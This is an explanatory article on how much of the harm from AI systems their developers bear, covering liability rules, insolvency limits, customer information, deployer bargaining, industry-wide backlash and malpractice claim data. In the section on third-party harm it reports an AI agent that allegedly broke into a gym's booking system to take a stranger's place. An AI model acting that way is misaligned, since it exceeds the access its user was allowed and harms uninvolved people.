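# What share of the harm from AI systems their developers bear

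## What it means for a developer to bear part of a harm

A developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains an AI model and offers it to others. When its AI system causes harm, the developer usually bears some of the cost. It may lose money through lawsuits, fines, insurance premiums and lost customers. Victims, users, other firms and governments bear the rest. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and say that a firm internalizes a cost when it has to bear that cost itself.

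The share of the harm a developer bears affects how much it has financial reason to spend on prevention. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million of expected harm. A developer that bears all the harm would save $5 million by adopting the measure. A developer that bears a tenth would save only $500,000, so it would lose money by adopting it. At that share, safety spending pays for itself only if each dollar prevents at least ten dollars of harm. People who run companies may also care about victims for non-financial reasons, which the share does not reflect.

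The share of the harm a firm bears also affects whether it operates at all. Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, uses the example of a steam railway whose sparks set fire to a farmer's crops. A railway that pays for the fires will keep running if the trains are worth more than the crops and has reason to close if they are not, whereas one that pays nothing will run either way. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a related result in a formal model, where firms adopt a risky new technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage it does to society.

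### The internalized share

The internalized share, written φ (the Greek letter phi), is the developer's expected private cost from a harm, divided by the expected total harm. At zero the developer loses nothing. At one it loses as much as the harm is worth. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, worry about the low end of that scale: firms that deploy AI agents without verifying their work keep the gains, while the wider risk falls on society. Six kinds of cost make up the developer's side:

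φ = (damages and settlements + defence costs + fines + insurance premiums + lost business + damage to the firm itself) ÷ total harm

Damage to the firm itself includes repair bills and the theft of its own code. When an insurer pays the damages, the developer's cost is the premium plus whatever the policy doesn't cover. Adding the insured damages would count the same loss twice.

Damages need a formula of their own, because most of the harm drops out before any money changes hands:

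damages = total harm × claim rate × chance of being paid × fraction of the loss recovered

The claim rate is the fraction of injured people who seek compensation from the party responsible. Suppose an AI system does $100 million of harm. Of the victims, 10% make a claim, 60% of those who claim receive something, and those who receive something recover 80% of their loss. Damages come to $4.8 million. Add some invented figures for the other costs, with no insurance and no damage to the developer itself, and the account looks like this:

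| Cost to the developer | Amount | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Damages and settlements | $4.8 million | Victims, who may owe part of it to their lawyers |
| Defence costs | $3 million | The developer's lawyers and experts |
| Lost business | $5 million | Nobody, or rival firms |
| Fine | $2 million | The state |
| Total | $14.8 million | |

φ is 14.8%. Victims are still $95.2 million out of pocket.

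The calculation depends on claimants being typical victims, which they may well not be. If people with large losses are more likely to sue, the 10% who claim might have suffered 40% of the losses. Damages would then be $19.2 million and φ would be 29.2%, with the same number of claimants. The percentages therefore have to be shares of dollars lost, because counting people can be badly misleading.

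Nobody has measured φ directly for an AI developer, and the total harm is as hard to measure as the payments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

### When courts make a firm pay

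A victim's chance of being paid depends heavily on the liability rule. Under negligence, a firm pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Negligence is the dominant rule, according to Shavell's economic survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005), and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. They generally require that the activity be uncommon and remain highly dangerous even with reasonable care. Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) argues that courts should drop the requirement that it be uncommon. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on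 AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how even manufacturers' "strict" liability for defective products has drifted toward negligence in complaints about design or warnings.

Under either rule, the firm is liable only if it caused the loss. Courts traditionally require the probability that it did to be above 50%, and Shavell shows how this can distort incentives. Suppose one developer's model was behind 40% of a large batch of similar frauds and nobody can tell which ones. Each victim can show only a 40% chance that the model was involved, so the developer pays nothing. At 60%, it could have to pay for the whole batch. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI played a part, and so wouldn't know to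 sue the developer. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no liability rule can work without a record linking an agent's decisions to its actions.

Courts also ask whether the harm was foreseeable, especially when someone else misused the product. OpenAI is contesting this point in a lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, and the company replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

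### What an estimate has to keep apart

The 14.8% in the invented case is an average share, the developer's part of all the harm. Decisions about safety depend on the marginal share, the developer's part of the next dollar of harm that more care would prevent. Under a negligence rule, the two can be very different.

Suppose a developer's system causes $20 million of expected harm a year, a $3 million filter would cut that to $12 million, every victim sues, and courts make no mistakes. A court would count the filter as reasonable care because it costs less than the $8 million of harm it prevents. A developer that uses the filter owes nothing, so its average share is zero, although $12 million of harm still happens. Without the filter, it owes the full $20 million. Dropping the filter therefore adds $8 million to the harm and $20 million to the developer's expected liability, for a marginal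 share of 20/8, or 2.5. Shavell describes this jump in liability at the legal standard and notes that it depends on how courts measure the harm. If they charged only for the harm beyond what a careful firm would have caused, the developer would owe $8 million and the marginal share would be one. The marginal share is zero for a second filter that courts don't require, because the developer already owes no damages.

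Insurance can produce the opposite pattern. If the premium doesn't depend on how careful the developer is, it raises the developer's average share of the harm but not its marginal share. Economists call the resulting weaker incentive to take care moral hazard. An insurer that can observe the developer's precautions and adjust the premium to reflect them restores at least part of that incentive.

φ describes what a developer can expect before anything has gone wrong, and a single payment after the event is a poor guide to that. Imagine ten similar accidents that each do $100 million of harm. One ends in a judgment of $120 million and nine cost the developer nothing. Anyone who looked only at the judgment would put the share at 120%, while across all ten it is 12%. Delay shrinks the figure further. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort claim can take several years, even decades, to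 reach final judgment. At a discount rate of 8%, $10 million due in eight years weighs about $5.4 million today.

A developer's losses also differ from what victims receive. Defence costs deter a firm but compensate nobody. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the time of the people involved cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Victims and taxpayers bear part of that cost, so not all of it counts as the developer's loss, but a record of compensation alone will understate what the harm cost the firm. Victims can also receive more than the developer loses. If a victim's health insurer covers the hospital stay, the developer may pay nothing for it.

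The harm a system causes excludes harm that would have happened without it. A fraudster who writes emails with a chatbot might otherwise have written them by hand and cheated fewer people, so only the additional harm counts. If $40 million of the hypothetical $100 million would have occurred anyway, the developer's $14.8 million is 24.7% of the remaining $60 million. The amount of harm attributed to the system depends on the alternative it is compared with. A chatbot may account for most of the fraud if the alternative is a world without chatbots, but for almost none if the fraudster would have used a rival's chatbot instead.

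φ can exceed one. A developer that compensates every victim in full and also pays its own lawyers has lost more than the harm. Punitive damages, which courts may add when conduct was especially bad, can have the same effect, and so can a scandal that drives away customers worth more than the injury. Nor is a share of exactly one always the right target. Once victims sue, an accident costs society the harm plus everybody's legal expenses, and Shavell concludes that the party responsible should ideally face the whole sum.

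### Four kinds of harm

Sorting harms by who gets hurt and how badly is more useful for estimating φ than sorting them by source, because a victim's relationship to the developer determines which of the six costs arise. Bengio and colleagues sort by source, dividing AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market.

Business customers can lose money when a model fails. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. Individual users can be injured. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Both are examples of customer harm, meaning harm to someone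 who buys or uses the system and can stop doing so. Because customers can leave, the developer has a reason to take care even without a lawsuit, provided customers can see the risk.

Third-party harm falls on people who have no dealings with the developer and so have no subscription to cancel. Some of this harm is accidental. Axios reports that an Australian man asked his AI agent to get him a place in a fully booked gym class, and the agent allegedly broke into the gym's reservations and took a stranger's place. Other harm comes from deliberate misuse, and people disagree about whether the developer should pay for it at all. Wentworth argues that it should, because a widely available product will always attract some misuse and only the designer can reduce it across all users. One commenter on the essay objected that this argument fails to distinguish carelessness from malice. A design change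 can protect millions of careless users at once, but a malicious user adapts to it and could easily have avoided causing harm in the first place.

The remaining kind of harm is catastrophe, meaning an event that kills thousands of people or does damage on a similar scale. The victims could include both customers and strangers. Catastrophe needs separate treatment because the damages could exceed everything the developer owns.

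### Who else may pay

The loss often falls first on the deployer, the firm that builds a developer's AI model into its own product or operations, as the travel agency did. In the basic version of Tsoy's model, deployers bear all the costs of accidents and the developer bears none directly. The developer still gains from safety, because deployers will pay more for access to a safer AI model. In practice, developers and deployers can divide the losses in other ways, by contract before an accident or in a settlement after it.

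Users can also owe damages, and several parties can owe them at once. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 injury for which a jury puts 1% of the fault on the victim, 1% on a wealthy defendant and 98% on a poor one. Under comparative negligence, the victim's award falls by 1%, to $99,000. If each defendant owes only its own share, the wealthy one pays $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole $99,000 from the wealthy defendant. Depending on the state, a wealthy developer could therefore pay far more than its share of the fault or far less than the harm.

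In the same work, Nguyen and colleagues tested how people assign fault when an AI system is involved. They gave 199 mock jurors scenarios with a victim, a deployer, a user and an AI system, and asked them to divide the fault. They then told the jurors that the system is not a legal person and had them divide the fault again without it. In 71 of the 97 valid responses that had put some blame on the AI, at least part of that blame moved to the victim or the user rather than the deployer. Much of this was simple rescaling of the remaining shares, and on a stricter measure that accounts for rescaling, the figure was 26 out of 95. The participants were online volunteers dividing percentages, not a jury that had sat through a trial, but a similar shift in court would lower what the company pays.

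Insurers may pay in place of any of these parties. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes insurance as the means by which the liability system operates in practice. Governments pay through public hospitals, police work and disaster relief. This spending reduces the victims' losses but does not change φ unless the government recovers the money from the developer.

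## What economic models say sets the share

In economic models, a developer's share of the harm depends on what courts make it pay, how much it owns, what its customers know about the risk, and how much of the industry it makes up. Each result depends on assumptions about what courts, buyers and rivals can see and do, and those assumptions don't always hold for AI developers.

### Liability and the level of activity

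In the standard model, a firm spends x on care each time it carries out an activity, which lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society, x*, minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm pays for every accident, so it faces that same sum and chooses x*. Under negligence, if courts require x*, the firm also chooses x*, because it would be liable if it spent less and would save nothing by spending more. Shavell credits the result to Brown, who published it in 1973.

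Strict liability and negligence lead to different levels of activity. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of taxi drivers who are as careful as the law requires but still occasionally hit pedestrians. Under negligence, the drivers owe those pedestrians nothing, so fares leave out the cost of the accidents. Passengers therefore take more rides than they would if fares included that cost, and more pedestrians get hurt. Strict liability would raise fares by the expected cost of the accidents, and passengers would take fewer rides.

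The same thing can happen with an AI service. A service might cost $10 a month per customer to run, plus $2 for proper care, and still do $3 of expected harm to strangers. In a competitive market, its price is $15 under strict liability and $12 under negligence. Someone who values the service at $13 will buy it under negligence, although it costs society $15 to provide. The developer takes the same care in both cases, but its average share of the harm is one under strict liability and zero under negligence. A low average share can therefore mean that a careful firm is doing too much of something dangerous at its victims' expense, so it doesn't prove that the firm is careless.

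This depends on courts being able to see how careful a firm was and knowing how careful it should have been. The legal standard leaves out any precaution they can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, and the AI counterpart might be how hard a developer's staff looked for dangerous behaviour before a release. Strict liability still influences these hidden choices because the firm pays whatever the reason for the accident. If courts set the standard too low, firms will do only what it requires. Small random errors in judging a firm's conduct may instead lead it to take extra care to be sure of meeting the standard. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a single standard for a whole industry also causes problems when some firms could cheaply do more than it requires.

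Negligence also gives developers a stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does when some victims never sue. Take the earlier example of a $3 million filter that cuts expected harm from $20 million to $12 million. Under strict liability, installing the filter saves the developer its expected share of the $8 million reduction, so it is worth installing only if the developer expects to pay for at least 37.5% of the harm. Under negligence, the filter frees the developer from liability altogether, which saves it that share of the whole $20 million, so a share of 15% is enough. At a claim rate of 10%, the developer would not install the filter under either rule.

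### Limited assets

A firm can't lose more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. If a firm has assets A and does harm H, and H is the larger, then the share it bears through damages is at most

φ = A / H

which is 30% in this case. Shavell also imagines an electric utility with $100 million of assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. If an accident would cost $5 billion, the utility has at most 2% of that at stake. It may build a plant that isn't worth the risk and then spend too little on running it safely.

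Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* describes damages that equal the harm up to a cap and stay at the cap when the harm is greater. It also distinguishes injurers who can't pay from injurers who escape liability, two groups that earlier work had treated as one. The distinction matters for estimates because escaping liability lowers the share at every size of accident, while insolvency lowers it only when the harm exceeds the cap.

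Consider a developer with $5 billion in assets that always pays what it can. Each year it has a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion accident and a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion one. Expected harm is $1.1 billion. The developer expects to pay $100 million for the smaller accident and $50 million for the larger one, so its average share is 13.6%. That figure is a poor guide to any particular decision:

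- Halving the chance of the smaller accident saves the developer a dollar for every dollar of harm prevented.
- Halving the chance of the larger accident saves it five cents.
- Halving the size of the larger accident, to $50 billion, saves it nothing, because it goes bankrupt either way.

So the developer has the least reason to pay for measures that contain a disaster once it has begun.

The problem is milder under negligence, for the reason shown in the filter example. Care also costs a firm less when it is close to bankruptcy, because victims would otherwise have taken the money it spends on care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that this matters little when accidents are unlikely.

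Insurance could pay the damages that a firm can't, but a firm with too few assets has little reason to buy it. If Shavell's injurer, who has $30,000, bought full coverage for a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses the victim would otherwise bear.

Future profits soften the limit. The owners of a bankrupt firm lose what it owns today and also what it would have earned later. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric built this into a model that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes. Give the developer above future profits worth $15 billion today, and the $100 billion accident costs its owners $20 billion. Their share rises from 5% to 20%. After a $6 billion accident they could even lose more than the harm, if nobody will lend them the last billion. (When A stands for a firm's market value, future profits are already in it and shouldn't go in twice.)

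The wish to survive can also make a firm less careful. Evans and Gilpatric find that a firm more likely to fail from weak profits than from an accident cuts its spending on care, and can take even less care than its limited assets would predict. They had polluters in mind, for whom care is purely a cost. A safer AI product might sell better, which would weaken the effect. Still, a start-up that depends on its next funding round looks more like their struggling firm than a large technology company does.

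### Customers who can see the risk, and those who can't

Harm to customers can also affect a developer through the price. Buyers care about the full price, Shavell's term for the market price plus the accident losses they expect to bear. Suppose a software seller has no legal liability and competition keeps prices at cost. The software costs $100 a year to supply, and its errors cost the average customer $40 a year. An extra $10 of testing would reduce those losses to $15.

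| What buyers perceive | Full price without testing | Full price with testing | Which seller wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller's true risk | $140 | $125 | The careful one |
| Only the average risk, $40 | $140 | $150 | The careless one |
| 30% of each seller's risk | $112 | $114.50 | The careless one |

Buyers who know each seller's risk will pay a dollar less for every dollar of harm they expect. The developer then bears the full harm to its customers, and liability adds nothing to its incentives. In Shavell's example, restaurant-goers know the average risk of food poisoning but can't tell which kitchens are clean. A restaurant that cleans up can't charge more for it, so none cleans up. If buyers instead perceive 30% of the risk, they value a $25 safety improvement at only $7.50, which doesn't cover the cost of the testing.

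Under strict liability, customers who expect full compensation don't need to know how risky a product is. Shavell makes an exception for harms such as death that money can't compensate for. Sellers could also offer a warranty, a promise to pay if the product does damage. But buyers who underestimate the risk may turn it down because they see a higher price and little benefit.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who were all at OpenAI when they wrote it, argue that buyers of AI will usually be poorly informed. They point out that people can't directly evaluate the safety of aviation software, and that complex machine-learning models present the same difficulty. The argument is more convincing for rare errors than for frequent ones. A law firm whose chatbot invents court cases will find out fairly soon and can cancel, but it will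 learn much less from experience about a fault that shows up once in ten million uses. A seller's reputation can stand in for the missing information, although *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that in theoretical work reputation becomes a weaker substitute as the number of competitors grows.

Prices make developers bear very little of the harm to third parties. Strangers get some protection when the same fault endangers the buyer. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of Volkswagen cars over a brake problem that could have hurt pedestrians as well as people in the car, and drivers want working brakes for their own sake. But when fraudsters use a voice-cloning tool on strangers, the tool's customers lose nothing from the fraud, and some will prefer a version without safeguards.

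### When a deployer stands in between

Tsoy models one developer, the provider, selling to several competing deployers. The provider first pays for safety training. It then bargains with each deployer over the fee for using the model. Each deployer adds safety training of its own, and finally the deployers compete for customers. A deployer's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider has used and k is the amount the deployer has added. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, and b sets how much imperfect training adds to it. The exponent β determines how quickly errors fall as data grows. The other exponent, ρ, lies between zero and one and reflects how well the provider's general-purpose data carries over to the deployer's business.

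Deployers will pay more for a safer model, but they bargain after the provider has spent its money, so they have no reason to hand over everything the model saves them. With equal bargaining power and subscription fees, the provider gets half of those savings. (Tsoy writes bargaining power as φ, which is different from the internalized share.) Per-use fees reduce the provider's portion because they raise a deployer's running costs and lose it business to rivals. With five deployers selling moderately similar products, the provider's portion falls from half to about 43%.

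If ρ is 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that a provider that gets half the return uses only a quarter of the safety data that would maximize the industry's total profit, as long as deployers still do some safety training of their own. The deployers then make up the whole shortfall, so the public gets the same level of safety, but at a higher cost, because each deployer has to do separately what the provider could have done once for all of them. Together the deployers would gain from paying the provider to do more, but they bargain one at a time.

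Tsoy finds that if making the provider liable only moves an existing cost from deployers to the provider, fees rise to match, and neither anyone's profits nor total safety spending changes. This result assumes that the provider and deployer can bargain over the deployer's safety spending as well as the fee. Court records can therefore overstate φ, because a developer that pays $10 million in damages and collects $10 million more in fees has borne none of the loss.

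Liability for harm that neither company used to pay for gives both a reason to invest in safety, but it also makes the whole business less profitable. The business then shrinks, and the return on safety investment falls with it. Tsoy finds that safety spending rises if training can prevent most of the new cost and falls if most of it is unavoidable.

The model covers low-impact errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows, and excludes catastrophic risks. Harm to strangers affects investment only to the extent that it hurts the companies, for instance through penalties or a damaged reputation.

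In Tsoy's model, deployers can tell how much safety they are paying for. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) assumes they can't, and reaches very different conclusions. In its model, a professional asks an AI system whether to go ahead with something risky and can pay to check the answer. The system is either reliable or hallucinating, and when it is hallucinating, its answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Only the developer knows how much it has invested in accuracy.

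To illustrate this set-up, suppose an engineer will earn $100,000 from a design, but 30% of such designs fail and do $3 million of harm to other people. The AI system is reliable 80% of the time. When it approves a design, the chance of failure is still about 4.5%, so the expected harm is $136,000, more than the engineer would earn. If a check that catches 80% of hallucinations finds none, the expected harm falls to about $31,000. An engineer who is liable for the harm would pay up to about $60,000 for that check. An engineer who can make the developer pay for the harm, and who has little reputation to lose, will build without the check.

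Making the user liable leads users to check the system's answers as much as they should. But it leaves the developer with no reason to improve the system, because buyers can't see the improvement and won't pay extra for it. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest in improvements, but can make users careless. It can also make users too cautious. Those with a lot of reputation at stake may avoid the system altogether if they know they won't bother to check its answers. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that users should be liable only where their checking is critical, and that the case for developer liability gets stronger once the technology is accurate enough to use without checks.

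Which model fits better depends on whether deployers can verify a developer's safety work. A bank that runs its own tests before signing a contract resembles the deployer in Tsoy's model more than a solo lawyer with a subscription does. Contracts can narrow the difference. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over its AI software's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit the company to investing more in avoiding infringement, since it will have to pay when its software infringes.

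### Market share and losses the whole industry feels

An accident can also hurt a developer's competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* raises the prospect of an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, that would damage the reputation of every AI company. If a public backlash costs the industry L, and each firm suffers in proportion to its size, a firm with market share s loses

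s × L

and its rivals lose the rest. Say an accident does $10 billion of harm and the backlash costs the industry $20 billion in lost business. A firm with 30% of the market loses $6 billion, which adds 60 percentage points to its φ. A firm with 5% loses $1 billion, which adds ten. The even spread is an assumption. Customers may single out the company responsible, in which case it loses more than its market share would suggest and some rivals gain.

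The same fraction applies when buyers know only the average risk. Shavell observes that one clean restaurant among many has a negligible effect on the average. A large seller affects the average more. In the software example, $10 of testing reduces customers' losses by $25. If the seller has 40% of the market, the average loss falls by $10, so buyers will pay $10 more for everyone's software, including its own, and the seller breaks even. Any smaller seller would lose money on the testing, while its rivals would get the higher price without paying for any.

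When courts can't tell which company's product caused an injury, they have sometimes divided the damages by market share. Suppose four developers with equal market shares each enable $100 million of fraud. Each pays $100 million, so its average share is 100%. If one of them cuts its own fraud by $50 million, total damages fall by $50 million but that developer saves only $12.5 million, so its marginal share is 25%. Shavell notes that courts could restore the full incentive by charging each firm according to the actual likelihood that it caused the harm, if they could determine it.

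This suggests that larger firms are likely to be more careful, and so are industries with a few big companies rather than many small ones. The race for customers complicates this prediction. Askell and colleagues list what the first company to market may gain, including customers who find it hard to switch and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. Safety testing takes time, so a company that does it risks losing those gains.

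If a few more months of testing would reduce the chance of a $50 billion backlash by two percentage points, the testing would be worth $1 billion to the industry and $250 million to a developer with a quarter of the market. If the delay would also send $400 million of that developer's profit to its rivals, it will launch without the extra testing. The industry as a whole wouldn't lose the $400 million, because other companies would earn it. If every developer waited, each could keep its customers and all would face a smaller risk.

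Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, and they think companies are more likely to solve it when they trust each other, gain little by cheating, and all stand to lose heavily if nobody takes care. A large shared loss therefore gives firms a good reason to reach an agreement, even though no single firm takes the loss fully into account. A rule that made every developer pass the same tests before release would also remove the disadvantage of being the only one to wait.

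Market share on its own may therefore predict little. Two companies with 45% each would both feel almost half of any backlash, but if they are neck and neck, a short delay could cost either of them the lead. Askell and colleagues cite research on continuing technological races which finds that a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is. They also admit that being first may not be worth much in AI. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some industries they have done better than the pioneers. If that holds for AI, waiting is cheap and the shared loss counts for more. Studies of pollution control, one of the few places where economists have tested whether concentrated industries take more care, have produced contradictory results, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

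## Claims and payments after medical, product and industrial harm

The best evidence on how many injured people seek compensation comes from hospitals, because they keep medical records on patients whether or not they make a claim. Researchers can search the records for injuries and check which injured patients made claims. In most other settings only the claims are recorded, so the number of injured people who never made one is unknown.

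### How many injured patients claim

As part of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, Localio et al. (1991) took the hospital records of 31,429 randomly chosen patients, all of whom had stayed in New York hospitals during 1984, and checked them against malpractice claims from across the state. Two doctors, working independently, had identified the injuries and judged which were due to negligence, according to a companion paper, *The nature of adverse events in hospitalized patients* (1991).

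Of the 280 patients injured by negligent care, eight had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, Localio and colleagues estimated the claim rate at 1.53%. Because there were so few claimants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 3.2%.

Statewide, New York had an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 malpractice claims, or one claim for every 7.6 injuries. This ratio, about 13%, overstates the share of victims who claimed, because most of the claims in the sample concerned events that the reviewers did not consider negligent injuries.

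Researchers who reviewed almost 15,000 records from Utah and Colorado in 1992 found the same mismatch as in New York, according to *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (2000). *Who Pays for Medical Errors?* (Mello, Studdert and colleagues, 2007) puts the claim rate in Utah and Colorado at 2.5%.

### What happens to a claim

*Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) examined a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. Doctors read each file and judged whether a medical error had caused an injury. Of the 889 claims in which the doctors found an error, 73% led to a payment, as did 28% of the 515 claims in which they found an injury but no error. The doctors could see how each case had ended, which may have influenced their judgments.

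These percentages describe claims, so they help estimate the chance that a claim is paid but not the claim rate. They also show how imperfectly the system separates careful defendants from careless ones. In the earlier example of a $3 million filter, courts made no mistakes, and a developer that used the filter owed nothing. Suppose instead that victims of a careless developer get paid 73% of the time, victims of a careful one get paid 28% of the time, and everyone who gets paid recovers the full loss.

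| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $20 million | $12 million |
| Chance that a claim is paid | 73% | 28% |
| Expected damages if every victim claims | $14.6 million | $3.4 million |
| Expected damages if 2.5% of victims claim | $365,000 | $84,000 |

If every victim claims, the filter saves the developer $11.2 million by preventing $8 million of harm, so the developer's marginal share is 140%, down from 250% with perfect courts. At the claim rate from Utah and Colorado, the developer saves about $281,000, and its marginal share is 3.5%. The developer has almost no incentive to use the filter mainly because so few victims claim, though mistakes in deciding claims also weaken the incentive somewhat.

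Payments also come late. In the sample that Studdert and colleagues studied, claims closed an average of five years after the injury. If claims over AI harm take as long, a count of what AI developers have paid so far will miss most of what they will eventually pay for harm that has already happened.

Studdert and colleagues found that administration, including lawyers, experts and courts, cost 54 cents for every dollar of compensation. Defending the claims cost almost $73 million, or 19 cents per dollar of the $376 million in compensation. Claimants presumably paid most of the other 35 cents to their own lawyers out of the compensation, so an estimate based on these figures should multiply damages by about 1.2, not 1.5, to allow for legal costs.

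### The share that hospitals bear

Mello and colleagues compared what injuries cost with what hospitals paid. This comes close to measuring φ directly, with a hospital in place of the developer. They used 465 injuries, 127 of them due to negligence, from 24 hospitals in Utah and Colorado. Doctors and professional insurance adjusters estimated each patient's extra medical care and lost work. The total also included lost household work, burial costs and, for negligent injuries only, pain and suffering.

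On the hospital's side the researchers counted two costs, the malpractice premium and any extra care that the hospital couldn't bill to anyone. These are the averages per admission, in 2005 dollars:

| | All injuries | Negligent injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of the injuries | $2,013 | $1,246 |
| Malpractice premium | $123 | $123 |
| Care the hospital couldn't bill for | $115 | $57 |
| Hospital's total cost | $238 | $180 |
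| Hospital's total cost ÷ total cost of injuries | 12% | 14% |
| Average of the individual hospitals' shares | 22% | 30% |

Mello and colleagues report the last row, with 22% as their headline figure. That figure gives every hospital's percentage equal weight, however much harm the hospital did. One hospital had injury costs of about $42 per admission and bore 92% of them, while another had costs of $4,769 and bore 5%. The researchers had only a sample of each hospital's patients, so by chance a hospital's sample could include almost no injuries even though the hospital still had a premium to pay. One hospital appeared to pay more than its injuries cost. Dividing average payments by average costs avoids this problem, so the 12% fits the definition of φ better.

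Nearly half of the hospital's cost came from care it wasn't paid for, rather than from lawsuits. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, paid a fixed amount for a hospital stay, so if an injury kept one of their patients in bed for another week, the hospital absorbed the expense. Many private insurers paid by the day and so covered the extra week. The researchers assumed that the hospital could bill for all of a second stay caused by an injury. The malpractice premium alone comes to 6% of the cost of all injuries and 10% of the cost of negligent ones.

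The marginal share was probably lower than the average because, as Mello and colleagues point out, malpractice premiums depend little on a provider's own record. If a hospital's premium didn't change when it became safer, preventing a dollar of injury costs would save it only about six cents, the cost of unbilled care.

Several choices in the study affect the 12%, and they don't all push it the same way:

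- **Doctors' premiums.** Most of the doctors involved probably had their own insurance, which the study leaves out. The hospital and doctor together bore more than the hospital alone.
- **Newborns.** The premiums cover injuries to newborns, but the injury costs exclude them. This makes the hospital's share look too high.
- **Caps on damages.** Utah and Colorado capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, which presumably kept premiums down. The researchers removed the cap when they estimated the harm, so hospitals in a state without one might bear more.
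- **The value of suffering.** With a lower estimate of pain and suffering, the average of the hospitals' shares rises from 22% to 30% for all injuries, and from 30% to 49% for negligent ones.
- **Lost patients.** A hospital with a bad reputation may lose business, and the study doesn't count that loss.

The definition of harm matters even more than these choices. Mello and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues of five kinds of injury to Medicare patients, which found that hospitals absorbed about two-thirds of the cost of the extra hospital care. That share is far above 12%, mainly because Zhan's team counted only the extra care during the original stay and left out the patient's later treatment, lost earnings and pain.

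### Why so few claimants can cost so much

In Utah and Colorado, 2.5% of negligently injured patients made a claim. Mello and colleagues say that about half of such claimants recover anything, so roughly one victim in eighty was paid. Yet hospitals' premiums came to 10% of the cost of negligent injuries, about eight times the share of victims who were paid.

People with serious injuries are much more likely to claim, which explains some of the gap. Deaths made up 26% of the claims that Studdert and colleagues reviewed but only 9% of the injuries in the hospital sample, most of which were temporary. The average payment was $485,348 and the median was $206,400, because a few large payments make up much of the money.

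Premiums also cover things that a count of compensated victims leaves out, such as lawyers' fees, the insurer's margin for uncertainty and claims by patients whose care was not negligent. In Studdert and colleagues' sample, claims that involved no error accounted for 12% of compensation and 21% of administrative costs.

Counting the victims who claim understates the payments more when injuries are more unequal, because badly injured victims bring the big claims. When a faulty AI system costs each of a million customers about $40, no one has a much larger loss than anyone else, so the fraction of people who claim is a fair guide to the fraction of losses they claim for.

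### Injuries at work and from products

Surveys can reach people whose injuries never appear in hospital records, but they rely on what respondents believe happened. *Accidental Injury Compensation in the United States* (Hensler, Marquis and colleagues, 1991) found that 19% of people with accidental injuries considered making a liability claim. Fewer will have made one. Victims of motor accidents used the liability system more than others because they were more likely to have serious injuries and to blame somebody else.

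The *RAND Survey of Compensation for Accidental Injuries in the United States* left out deaths, injuries that put people in institutions and injuries from pharmaceutical products (Hensler, 2012). These cases are among the most likely to end in a large claim, so the 19% figure is a weak guide to the share of losses that people try to recover.

A later RAND survey covered more than 17,000 adults, about 3,000 of whom had suffered a significant injury or illness in 2017. Ellen Bublick, reviewing the results in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, reports that 26.1% of those affected blamed someone else, 7.1% sought compensation and 2.1% sued. Many illnesses are nobody's fault, so 2.1% isn't the share of wronged people who sue. Among people who blamed someone, about 27% sought compensation, rising to 93% when the injury or illness was extremely serious.

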